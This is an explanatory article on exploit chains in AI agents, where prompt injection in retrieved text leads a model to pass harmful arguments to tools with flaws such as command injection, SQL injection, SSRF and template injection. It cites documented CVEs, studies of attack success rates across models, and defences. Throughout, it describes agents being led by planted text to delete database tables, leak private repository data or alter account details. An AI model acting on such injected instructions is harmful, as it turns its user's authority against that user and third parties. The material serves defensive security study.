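# Exploit chains that combine prompt injection with conventional software flaws in AI agents

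## Agents, tools, prompt injection and the software flaws involved

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call by name with arguments, such as a database search or a file write. Agents answer email, repair code and fill in web forms, and in doing so they read a lot of text written by strangers. Some of that text may contain instructions meant for the model. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection.

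The tools an agent uses are conventional programs with conventional bugs. One tool might insert a file name directly into a system command, and another might fetch any web address it receives. If only the agent can call a tool, an attacker can't reach its bugs directly but can reach them through an injected instruction. In a combined chain, planted text leads the agent to pass harmful input to a tool, and that input exploits a flaw in the tool.

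### One turn of an agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrid systems that combine AI models with traditional software. An agent usually has one or more language models, a memory, a set of tools, and an environment the tools can access, such as a browser, a file system or a company database.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to pack a coat for New York. The software around the model puts the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and a description of each available tool into one long text, called the context. The model reads the context and generates a structured request with the name of a tool, `get_weather`, and an argument, `location`, with the value "New York". A language model only produces text, so the request has no effect until the surrounding software reads it and runs the function with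 that name. The software adds the function's result, such as "72°F, partly cloudy", to the context and runs the model again. The model can then answer the user or request another tool.

The model generated the value "New York" after reading everything in the context. If the context had also included a web page about New York, whoever wrote that page would have had some influence over the value. The tool's result then enters the same context as the user's question, as text, and can influence the next call.

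Kim and colleagues separate retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which make changes such as writing files, sending emails or running commands. An agent asked to update a file will typically call a tool that reads it, generate the new content and call a tool that writes it. In traditional software, a programmer fixes most of that sequence in advance, but a flexible agent chooses it during the task based on whatever is in its context. An attacker who controls part of the context can therefore sometimes change the sequence of tool calls as well as their arguments.

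### What MCP standardises and what it leaves unchecked

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that communicates with the server on the model's behalf. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which announced the fifth release of the specification. That release is still current, and the project aims to publish the next on 30 March 2027, according to its blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

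Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, uses the weather lookup as its worked example. The protocol defines the format of a few messages. The client asks the server for its list of tools, and each entry has a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts and their types. To use a tool, the client sends the name and arguments, and the server returns a result or an error. Clients should also pass the tool's own errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again.

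The schema in the example requires `location` to be a string, so it accepts "New York" but also any string that would do harm if the server pasted it into a command. A developer can write a stricter schema, but whether a well-formed value is also safe depends on the server's code. The specification says servers must validate all inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and should show the arguments before sending them. No message in the protocol proves that servers or clients have done any of this. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), stated that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

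*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MCP standardises the format of a call but does not limit privileges or ensure that a tool's description matches what its program does. The paper adds that, in practice, many servers have direct access to local files, processes and networks, and rely on the agent to construct arguments safely.

The US National Security Agency reached a similar view in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Many implementations had no authentication, and a server that a user had already approved could often change its behavior without asking for consent again. In the agency's example of a careless deployment, a developer puts a weather server online without restrictions because it handles nothing sensitive, and someone later repurposes it to look up people or assets at a location. The July release, which came after the guidance, tightened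 authorization. But SecurityWeek reported in *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* that the same overhaul moves critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, so security probably depends on careful implementation at least as much as before.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Several people noticed prompt injection in 2022. On 3 May the AI security company Preamble privately warned OpenAI about it, according to the company's later account, *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, an old attack on databases, and used the phrase "prompt-injection attack". The name spread in September, after Riley Goodside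 posted examples in which GPT-3, told to translate a text, followed an instruction inside the text instead. The next day, Willison (2022) independently proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and Willison (2025) credited the earlier tweet.

Willison traced the problem to developers' programs, which joined a prewritten instruction and the user's text into a single string and sent it to GPT-3. The model had no reliable way to tell where the instruction ended and the user's text began. Goodside had also tried a longer instruction that warned the model about tricks in the text, but the trick still worked.

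The injection was direct in those first cases because the attacker was the person typing. An injection is indirect when it sits in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker may never interact with the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score job applications. A candidate's CV contains a line telling the model to approve it, which the model reads as an instruction but which is hidden from the recruiter.

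Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first account of indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they had built on GPT-4. When Bing's browser sidebar was open, text on a page could steer the model even if the reader couldn't see it. Most importantly for combined chains, injected text could control whether and how the model called other programs. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, which in 2023 was still mostly a warning about future systems. Three years later, Kim and colleagues rank the outside attacker who can only plant text as the most constrained type they consider, and also as a highly realistic one.

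### The conventional flaws

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, divides threats to MCP systems into novel ones and traditional ones that AI and MCP amplify. The flaws defined here are traditional. Several of them occur because a program mixes outside text with its own instructions and passes the mixture to something that interprets it.

Command injection happens when a program builds an operating system command from outside input and fails to neutralise characters that have a special meaning there, according to the standard definition reproduced in CVE Insight's *CWE-78*. For example, a website might shrink photos by running a command that includes each file name. The command interpreter reads certain punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of the next, so a file name containing them can start a second command that the site's developer never wrote. In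 argument injection, a related flaw, the program stays the same but the attacker chooses its options. Either flaw can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine.

SQL injection is the same mistake with a database. Programs query databases in SQL, which puts single quotation marks around text. If a library catalogue pastes a reader's search into a query, the surname O'Brien may break it, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and the rest as part of the query. An attacker can exploit this by entering text that changes what the query does. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the value separately from the query so that the database never interprets it as SQL.

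In template injection, the interpreter is a template engine, software that fills placeholders in a prewritten page or letter. The flaw occurs when outside text becomes part of the template and the engine evaluates it. For example, if a greeting-card site has this flaw and a customer types the placeholder for today's date in the name field, the card will show the date where the name should be. Some engines can also evaluate general program code.

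In cross-site scripting, the interpreter is the visitor's browser. A site displays outside text without marking it as plain text, so the browser treats it as part of the page. In a mild case, a stray formatting code in a guestbook comment turns every later comment bold. If the comment contains a script, the browser runs it with the same privileges as the site's own scripts, which may include access to the visitor's logged-in account.

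Path traversal and server-side request forgery (SSRF) both concern addresses. A site that serves manuals from one folder by file name has a path traversal flaw if someone can craft a name that uses the file path notation for "one level up" to reach accounts stored in a neighboring folder. SSRF arises when a server fetches a web address that someone gives it and, in the standard definition from CVE Insight's *CWE-918*, "does not sufficiently ensure" that the request goes to the expected destination. For example, chat programs that preview pasted links fetch the page from their own server. If a link points to the settings page of a printer inside the company network, the server can open that page even though the person who pasted the link could not.

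Programs serialize their working objects by writing them out as a string of data, and later deserialize the string to rebuild the objects. In some formats, the data specifies what kind of object to create. Deserializing untrusted data in these formats is unsafe because creating an object can run code. For example, a game that loads a friend's saved file in such a format could create an object that deletes documents. The NSA guidance warns of the same risk in MCP systems, where strict checks on serialized content are up to the implementer.

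Privilege escalation means gaining rights that nobody granted. For example, if the administrator's account on a family computer runs a clean-up script every night, a guest account that can edit the script effectively has the administrator's powers. Privilege escalation is sometimes a flaw in its own right and sometimes the result of one of the other flaws.

### Sources, sinks and the confused deputy

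Security analysts describe many of these flaws as a path through a program from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if such data reaches it unchecked. Sun and colleagues built a scanner that searches MCP servers for such paths. They treat the arguments of each MCP tool as sources, and functions that run shell commands, send web requests, or open files as sinks. The scanner raises an alert only if data can travel from a source to a sink without passing a suitable check, such as code that resolves a file path and confirms that it stays inside the permitted folder.

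A safe path includes a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and should be checked. An agent has more of these boundaries than its developers may expect. The NSA advises organisations to place agents, plugins, models and users in separate trust zones, and to treat each step's output as untrusted input to the next, even when the component that produced it has been vetted.

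Sun and colleagues leave out tools whose stated purpose is to run arbitrary commands. When a shell tool runs a command, data goes only where it was intended to go, so the code has no flaw for a path search to find. The tool can still do harm on a stranger's behalf. This fits an older security concept, the confused deputy, in which a privileged program is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

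Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem after an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. According to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), Tymshare's programmers had modified a compiler (a program that translates source code) to record which language features customers used. To let it write those statistics, they gave it permission to write any file in its home directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

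Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler cannot refuse to write files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It cannot check for the billing file's name either, because other files were also sensitive and more would be added. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy argues that the compiler acted for both the customer and the company and could not express whose authority it meant to use for a given file. Hardy preferred to use a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file and did not have one.

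An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has its user's authority over mail, files or code, but it also takes in text from people who have no such authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may therefore never have a complete fix.

### How the industry labels flaws

A CVE number identifies one flaw in one product. For example, CVE-2025-49596 is a remote code execution flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. A CWE number identifies a type of flaw in a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains.

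| Flaw | CWE | Operation at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 78 | Running a system command |
| Argument injection | 88 | Starting a permitted program with options |
| SQL injection | 89 | Querying a database |
| Template injection | 1336 | Evaluating a template |
| Cross-site scripting | 79 | Displaying a web page |
| Path traversal | 22 | Opening a file |
| SSRF | 918 | Sending a web request |
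| Unsafe deserialization | 502 | Rebuilding an object |
| Improper privilege management | 269 | Granting or using rights |

CWE entries differ in breadth. MITRE's *CWE-77*, which covers command injection in general, is a "class", a deliberately abstract category, while MITRE's *CWE-918* is a "base" weakness, specific enough to suggest methods of detection and prevention. Similar bugs can therefore be filed under neighbouring numbers, and the NSA lists four (77, 78, 94 and 95) for code execution in MCP systems alone. A chain that combines prompt injection with a conventional flaw needs at least two labels. GCVE's copy of the SSRF entry, *CWE-918*, gives an example, CVE-2023-32786, in which prompt injection (CWE-1427) in a framework for building on language models lets an attacker make the service fetch an arbitrary address (CWE-918).

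The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, with scores of 9 and above counted as critical. The base score reflects factors such as whether an attack works over a network, whether it requires an account or user action, and how badly it affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. The base score does not account for how likely anyone is to attempt the attack.

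## How injected text reaches a software flaw

`aws-mcp-server`, an MCP server that lets agents run commands for Amazon's cloud services, had a command injection flaw (CVE-2025-5277). Servers like this often run on a developer's own machine, where an outsider can't call them. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) draws on research by the security company Snyk to describe how planted text can still reach the flaw. The outsider puts an instruction in a file in a code repository. A developer later adds that file to a coding assistant's context and asks for a list of the company's cloud storage. The model requests the right tool, but the planted text causes it to add a second command to the argument. The server runs both commands with its own privileges, which may include access to the company's cloud account.

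### The links of a combined chain

This chain has six links. Each one depends on a condition, and the attack fails if any of the conditions is missing.

| Link | What must hold | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads planted text | An outsider can write to something the agent retrieves | Keeping outside content out of the task |
| The model follows the text | The model treats it as an instruction | The model ignores or refuses it |
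| The model picks a tool | A tool with a useful flaw is available at that moment | Withholding the tool while outside text is in the context |
| The model fills an argument | The argument can hold a harmful value | An argument that accepts only, say, an item number |
| The tool passes the argument to a sink | The tool does not check the value | Validation, or an interface that keeps data apart from commands |
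| An effect follows | The tool has rights or network access that the attacker lacks | An account or sandbox without them |

An agent that answers email or browses the web can hardly avoid reading text from strangers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that once this text is in the context, it has the same privileges as the user's request.

Models vary widely in how often they follow injected text. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models with injected requests that looked like part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might use for high-volume work, attempted the unauthorised action in an average of 60% of trials, while 15 flagship models averaged 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The test software blocked the actions, so these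 rates measure only how often a model tries.

A model that follows the injected text must still make a call the attacker can use. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can influence which tool the model chooses, what arguments it passes, and how it interprets earlier results. But the sequence of calls can vary between runs even when the inputs are similar (Wu, Nan and colleagues, *ChainFuzzer*, 2026), so an attacker can't be sure of getting the intended sequence. Developers can also limit what the model supplies. For a ticket-selling assistant that needs information about a concert, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian propose that the model supply only an event identifier and the application decide which web address to contact.

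The last two links involve no model. Once the tool receives the argument, ordinary code determines what happens, so the same value will usually have the same effect each time.

### The model's part in the flaw

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) define an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability as "a software vulnerability triggered by the action of LLMs". A model has to take part in the exploit, so a flaw doesn't qualify merely because it occurs in AI software. Only 41 of the 2,888 flaws they collected from AI projects met the definition. They describe three roles the model can have.

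In one role, the model produces something executable, such as program code, a database query or a shell command, and the application runs it. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, had a flaw of this kind in a component for solving maths problems (CVE-2023-29374). In another role, the model chooses an action by selecting a tool or constructing its arguments, as in the `aws-mcp-server` chain. Ma and colleagues give the example of `mcp-markdownify-server`, which converts documents and web pages into a plain text format (CVE-2025-5273). In the remaining, more passive role, the model writes a reply that later code displays or parses unsafely. vLLM, a program for running language models, had such a flaw in the code that extracts tool calls from a model's reply (CVE-2025-9141).

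The boundary of the definition is a little blurry. Anyone who can connect to `mcp-markdownify-server` could presumably send it the same harmful arguments without a model. Ma and colleagues include the flaw because, as they describe it, an attacker exploits it through a model's choice of arguments. They exclude an SSRF flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, because the caller controls the request directly through a parameter. Whether a tool's flaw is "in the loop" can therefore depend on who can call the tool, and so on the deployment as well as the code.

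The role of the model also affects how developers should repair a flaw. Ma and colleagues asked AI coding agents to fix the flaws in their collection, and compared the failed patches with the developers' own. LlamaIndex, another framework, ran SQL written by a model, and one kind of query could create files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). A coding agent's patch searched the SQL for dangerous keywords, but it also rejected harmless queries in which a name contained a word like "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead used a database feature that refuses the dangerous operation itself. ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program, displayed model-written HTML unsafely (CVE-2024-3402). A coding agent's patch cleaned the HTML on the usual route to the screen but missed another route, while the developers' patch cleaned it at the point of display. In both cases the developers made the repair at the sink, so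 it worked however the model worded its output and whichever route the output took.

### Plugin4Shell, a flaw that needs no injected text

Agents can also have serious flaws that don't involve the model. On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR, which sells its own marketplace for agent add-ons, disclosed one that affected Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These coding agents install plugins from online marketplaces. To stop a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace can pin it to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code.

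AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned snapshot but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make an agent install different code while the pin still appeared to be in force. That code ran with the user's permissions. AIR calls this zero-click remote code execution because a victim who already has the plugin doesn't need to do anything else.

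The trust boundary between the plugin's repository and the agent's installer failed. The attack did not require a model to read a planted instruction or choose a tool, so an agent whose model resisted every prompt injection would have been equally exposed. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, Plugin4Shell is a flaw in the LLM ecosystem, not an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability.

The repair is also conventional. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes it as one line of code that compares the installed snapshot with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and told AIR it would not patch the tool. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (6 October 2026) found no sign of a fix for Copilot and no CVE number for the flaw.

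### Does the model carry the attack or cause it?

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that a language model carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, and that the model "usually does not create the underlying vulnerability". They apply this to eight classes of web flaw, using documented cases for five and scenarios of their own for the other three. In template injection, for example, a model that passes outside text to the template engine gives the attacker a new way to exploit an existing flaw.

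They also built a test application, TicketOracle, an assistant that answers questions about concerts. Its one tool fetched any web address the model supplied, including those of an administrative interface that accepted requests only from the same machine. In April 2026 they tried four direct SSRF attacks on it, ten times each with each of seven models. Llama 3.3 70B complied with all 40 attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 complied with none. The application had the same flaw in every test, but whether an attacker could exploit it depended on the model.

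This fits the carrier account but is a weak test of it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian put the flaw in the tool on purpose, and the attacker's text contained the full target address, so the model had little to do except pass it on. *Silent Egress* (2026), which studies agents that leak data after reading a web page, describes the model doing more. The attacker can state a goal in ordinary language and the model works out the request, so the attacker doesn't need to know the tool's name or the format of its arguments. The flaw is still in the tool, but the model supplies some of the skill that exploiting it used to require.

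The carrier account is harder to apply to attacks in which the tool works as intended. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed that an outsider could post an issue (a public comment about a software project) that led a user's agent to leak data from the user's private repositories. The agent used GitHub's official MCP server, and the user had given the agent access to those repositories. The report, as reproduced by the AI Incident Database, states that "this is not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself" but a problem with the architecture of the agent system. GitHub therefore couldn't solve the problem alone by patching the server.

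Mellafe Zuvic gives a similar example involving money. An agent has a tool that changes the account where a merchant receives payments, and planted text leads the model to supply the attacker's account number. The number is in the right format, so it passes the schema check. Mellafe Zuvic examined LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a value is authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's normal code accepted the attacker's account. A separate check rejected the same call because the account was not on a list the operator had verified.

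The carrier account could still hold here if the missing check is classified as a conventional flaw. That is reasonable for the payment tool, since an operator can list a merchant's real accounts in advance and the tool, or a program in front of it, can enforce the list. It is less convincing for the GitHub case. The user may well want the agent to read private repositories and write in public ones, so each call could be legitimate on another day. The calls are wrong because an outsider asked for them, and neither the tool nor the arguments contain that information. The harm seems to come from the agent's authority combined with the model's inability to keep track of whose instructions it is following.

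When a tool has an injection flaw, the model mainly passes the attacker's text to it, and fixing the tool breaks the chain. If the harm comes from an action the agent is permitted to take, developers have to restrict the agent's authority or check who is entitled to the action. To assess both kinds of risk before any flaw is known, David C suggests considering the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

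### Direct and delayed chains

The `aws-mcp-server` chain needs only one tool call after the model reads the file. Many agents combine several tools, and Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways data moves between them. In a direct dependency, the output of one tool becomes an argument of the next, as when a search returns a web address and a download tool fetches it. In an indirect dependency, one tool saves the data, perhaps in a file, database, search index or cache, and another tool uses it later.

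Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense for the task, but together they run a stranger's text as a program. Wu and colleagues found that 302 of the 365 flaws they confirmed in agents required more than one tool. A developer who tests each tool separately can easily miss such flaws.

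Storage can also delay an attack. In a variant of the TicketOracle test, the attacker leaves a concert review that contains an instruction. Nothing happens until another customer asks about that concert and the agent reads the reviews. The attacker may have left long before then, and the customer who triggers the attack is innocent. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) point out in *Prompt Injection 2.0* that instructions stored in a database can lie dormant in this way, which makes them hard to detect.

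An agent's long-term memory is a particularly useful place for an attacker to store injected text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian construct a scenario in which the conventional flaw comes before the model's mistake. The flaw is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Here the other site is an AI assistant, and the request saves a false note in its memory about where to send payments. Days later, the user asks for payment details and the assistant retrieves the note.

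The note can be a false statement with no instruction in it, so a filter that looks for commands in stored text could miss it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the assistant verify the origin of each request to save a memory, ask the user to confirm important ones, and record where every memory came from. Without that record, the model could not tell the false note from something the user had asked it to remember.

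*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats poisoned memory as one of seven stages in an attack that resembles malware. Prompt injection provides the initial access, poisoned memory lets the attack persist, and later stages include spreading to other systems and users. The seven stages describe a whole campaign, which could go through the six links from planted text to effect several times.

### Repeated attempts

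An attacker can try more than once, and this changes the value of a defence that works most of the time. Take an invented example in which a model follows planted text in 5% of attempts, and the rest of the chain always works when it does. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all 50 of them fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8%. The probability of at least one success is

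1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Suppose better training halves the rate to 2.5%. The probability of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to 1 − 0.975^50, or about 72%. To lower it to 10%, the developers would have to cut the rate to about 0.2%.

Real attempts may be far from independent. In the TicketOracle results, 30 of the 35 combinations of model and attack either succeeded in all ten trials or failed in all ten. The ten trials also took place within one conversation, so the model's earlier answers could influence the later ones. If all 50 attempts with a given text succeed or fail together, sending it 50 times is no better than sending it once, and an average success rate of 5% gives the attacker only a 5% chance. Attempts with different texts against different agents should be closer to independent, so the 92% figure is a better guide there.

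Repairing the tool doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. Suppose the flaw is command injection and the developers rewrite the tool so that no argument can start a second command. The planted text then can't start one through that tool, whether the model follows it in 5% of attempts or all of them, and whether there is one attempt or 50. The agent's other tools are as exposed as before, and an attacker can still use the repaired tool to do any harm that its permitted commands allow.

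## Model output run as code or queries, or rebuilt as program objects

When a tool runs a fixed command with one blank, its developers can check what goes into the blank. Some AI software instead has the model write the whole command, such as a formula, a database query or a short program, and runs whatever the model returns. Of the 41 flaws that Ma and colleagues classified as LLM-in-the-loop, 20 involved model-written code or expressions, and another 7 involved database queries.

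### Why software runs what a model writes

Language models are unreliable at some jobs that ordinary programs do perfectly. A model may get digits wrong when it multiplies two long numbers, but it can usually write the right formula for a computer to work out. It can't read ten million sales records, but it can write a query that adds them up. Developers also run model-written code to filter search results and draw charts.

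Python, the language developers use for most agents, makes it easy to run model output as code. Its `eval` function evaluates text as a Python expression, so the text "17 * 23" produces 391. But a Python expression can also open a file or start another program. If a developer uses `eval` to calculate arithmetic in the model's replies, anyone whose text influences a reply has some control over what code runs.

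LangChain's component for maths problems, LLMMathChain, prompted the model to turn a word problem into Python and then ran the result (CVE-2023-29374). An attacker who could insert text into the problem could get the model to write a different program, which would run with the application's privileges. LangChain's developers later replaced the Python interpreter with a library that evaluates only numerical expressions.

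Vanna, a Python library that answers questions about a database, had a similar flaw a year later (CVE-2024-5565). By default, it also charted the answer using Python code written by the model. An injected instruction in the question could replace the charting code with something else. Vanna's developers responded with a guide warning users about the feature and advising them to run it in a sandbox if outsiders could reach it. LangChain could remove most of Python because it only needed arithmetic, but charting requires much more of the language, which may be why Vanna's developers recommended isolation instead.

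### Questions that become SQL

SQL is a smaller language than Python, but its commands can change and delete data. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) examines chatbots that answer questions by writing SQL. A prompt-to-SQL injection is text that leads the model to write a harmful query, which the application then runs. The paper extends *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Castro and colleagues, 2023), which covered only LangChain. It adds LlamaIndex, whose code for answering questions with SQL is very similar to LangChain's.

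LangChain answered a question in three steps. It first sent the model the question, prewritten instructions and a description of the database's tables, and asked for a query. It then ran the query. Finally, it added the results to the prompt and asked the model for an answer in plain English. One version of the chatbot could run only one query per question, while another could run several.

Pedro and colleagues built a small job board with a chatbot to test the attacks. One table in its database held users' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another held job adverts. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of SQL statement. The attacker was an ordinary visitor with a web browser who had not seen the site's code or database layout. Pedro and colleagues ran each attack 20 times with GPT-3.5.

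| Attack | Success, single query | Success, several queries | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete tables | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Change records | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Copy out the users table | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Change data despite an instruction against it | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Read another user's data despite an instruction against it | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
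| Plant a false answer in a job advert | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Plant an instruction that changes another user's email address | Not applicable | 100% | Query checking, guard model |

The first three attacks hardly needed an injection. LangChain's default instructions limited the number of results and the tables a query could use, but they did not forbid changing or deleting data, so the chatbot deleted tables when a visitor asked it to. The visitor was not allowed to delete tables, but the chatbot's account was, much as Tymshare's compiler could overwrite a billing file that its customer could not.

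Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the instructions. One rule banned statements that change data, and another told the model to return only the current user's records. Each rule stopped some attempts, but differently worded requests got past both.

In the last two attacks, the attacker reaches the chatbot indirectly, by posting a job advert that contains an instruction. The chatbot reads the advert when someone else asks about jobs. One attack made the chatbot falsely answer that there were no jobs. The other, more serious, made it change another user's email address in the database and then answer the original question normally. If the new address belonged to the attacker, they could request a new password and take over the account.

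The attack that produced the false answer used prompt injection but was not really a combined chain. The database ran only the harmless query that the user's question called for, so no check on queries could have stopped the attack.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on seven models, five of which could run both versions of the chatbot reliably. All four attacks on the restricted chatbot worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 also changed the email address, but then either revealed the attack in their answer or kept repeating the change without answering. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. These models are several years old, and current models would probably resist more of the attacks that require breaking a rule. Results for the first three attacks would probably change less, because LangChain's default instructions did not forbid deleting data or reading other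 people's records.

The study also tested five open-source applications, installed on the researchers' own machines. Two hired security analysts had up to three hours to attack each one. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and attack that were possible. A language model that Pedro and colleagues had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11.

Ordinary code made some combinations impossible. Dataherald refuses any query that would change data, so the two attacks that write to the database did not apply to it. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, which rules out the attack that needs a second. Neither limit depends on which model the application uses.

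### Defences for generated queries

Parameterised queries, the standard remedy for SQL injection, don't fit these chatbots because the model writes the query as well as the values. Tools that look for outside text inside a fixed query have the same problem. Pedro and colleagues therefore built four other defences into LangShield, an extension for LangChain.

Query checking analyses the model's SQL before it runs and can reject everything except statements that read data. Query rewriting limits which rows the SQL can reach. If the model's query selects every email address in the users table, LangShield substitutes a version of the table that contains only the current user's row, so the query returns only that user's address. Each technique took less than two milliseconds on average.

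Preloading puts the current user's data into the model's context before the conversation starts, so the model needs to query the database less. Pedro and colleagues consider it effective against attempts to read other people's data, but it seems weaker than rewriting because the model can still write a query unless the developer also removes its access to the table.

The guard is a second model that inspects the query's results before the first model reads them. The best version flagged 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. However, many of the malicious texts were machine-written variations on the analysts' originals, and the analysts had not been trying to get past a guard. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks could circumvent it.

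LangShield does not set database permissions, because developers have to do that in the database system, not in the framework. Pedro and colleagues still recommend setting them. A read-only account would have stopped every data-changing attack in the table, without any analysis of the SQL.

There is little evidence of actual damage. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up article by the same researchers, reports that public accounts of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare, and suggests limited disclosure and the novelty of such systems as likely reasons. Attackers may also have made few attempts. But the article cites recorded flaws in frameworks already in use, including CVE-2024-8309 and CVE-2025-67509, as evidence that the weakness can be exploited in practice.

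### Formulas and templates

Langroid, another Python framework, evaluated formulas written by the model (CVE-2025-46725). One of its agents answers questions about a collection of documents, and the model writes a plan that can include a calculation on a table. Langroid passed the calculation to the `eval` function of pandas, a library for working with tables. According to Ma and colleagues, an attacker could get the agent to put a malicious expression in that part of the plan and possibly take over the machine.

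INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the Langroid flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3 and 8.1 under version 4. A second Langroid agent, which answers questions about tables, had the same weakness, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025). Langroid 0.53.15 fixed both by sanitising input by default, and its developers added warnings to the documentation. INCIBE says the sanitising addresses "the most common attack vectors", so less common ones may still work.

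A model's reply can also run as code when developers only meant to display it. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) documented an application that used a model's reply as a template for Jinja2, a Python template engine. An attacker who got the model to include a template expression in its reply could therefore run code on the server, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain how this could extend to operating system commands. The developers could have prevented this attack by writing the template themselves and inserting the reply as the value of a placeholder, because Jinja2 would then have printed the expression as ordinary text.

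Liu and colleagues found that agent developers often rely on instructions to the model even where a check in code would work. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, instructed its model to reject requests that posed potential security risks. BiSheng, a platform for building AI applications, instead used a code check at one point where text reaches `eval`, accepting only specific numeric values. The researchers' automated tool could not bypass this check, and they judged such strict checks secure after reviewing the code by hand. A program can therefore use `eval` on model output safely if it restricts the permitted text tightly enough.

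### The search filter in Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, also checked text in code before evaluating it, but the check failed (CVE-2026-26030). In the first post of a series on agent frameworks, Microsoft described how a single prompt could make an agent start a program on its host machine.

The attack worked only if the attacker could influence the agent's input through prompt injection and the agent used Semantic Kernel's search plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store in its default configuration. A vector store keeps each text with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a program can find texts similar to a query.

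Microsoft's researchers built a hotel finder to demonstrate the flaw. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The plugin filters out hotels in other cities, then ranks the rest by similarity. To make the filter, Semantic Kernel generated a one-line Python function as text, put the city's name between quotation marks inside it, and evaluated the result with `eval`.

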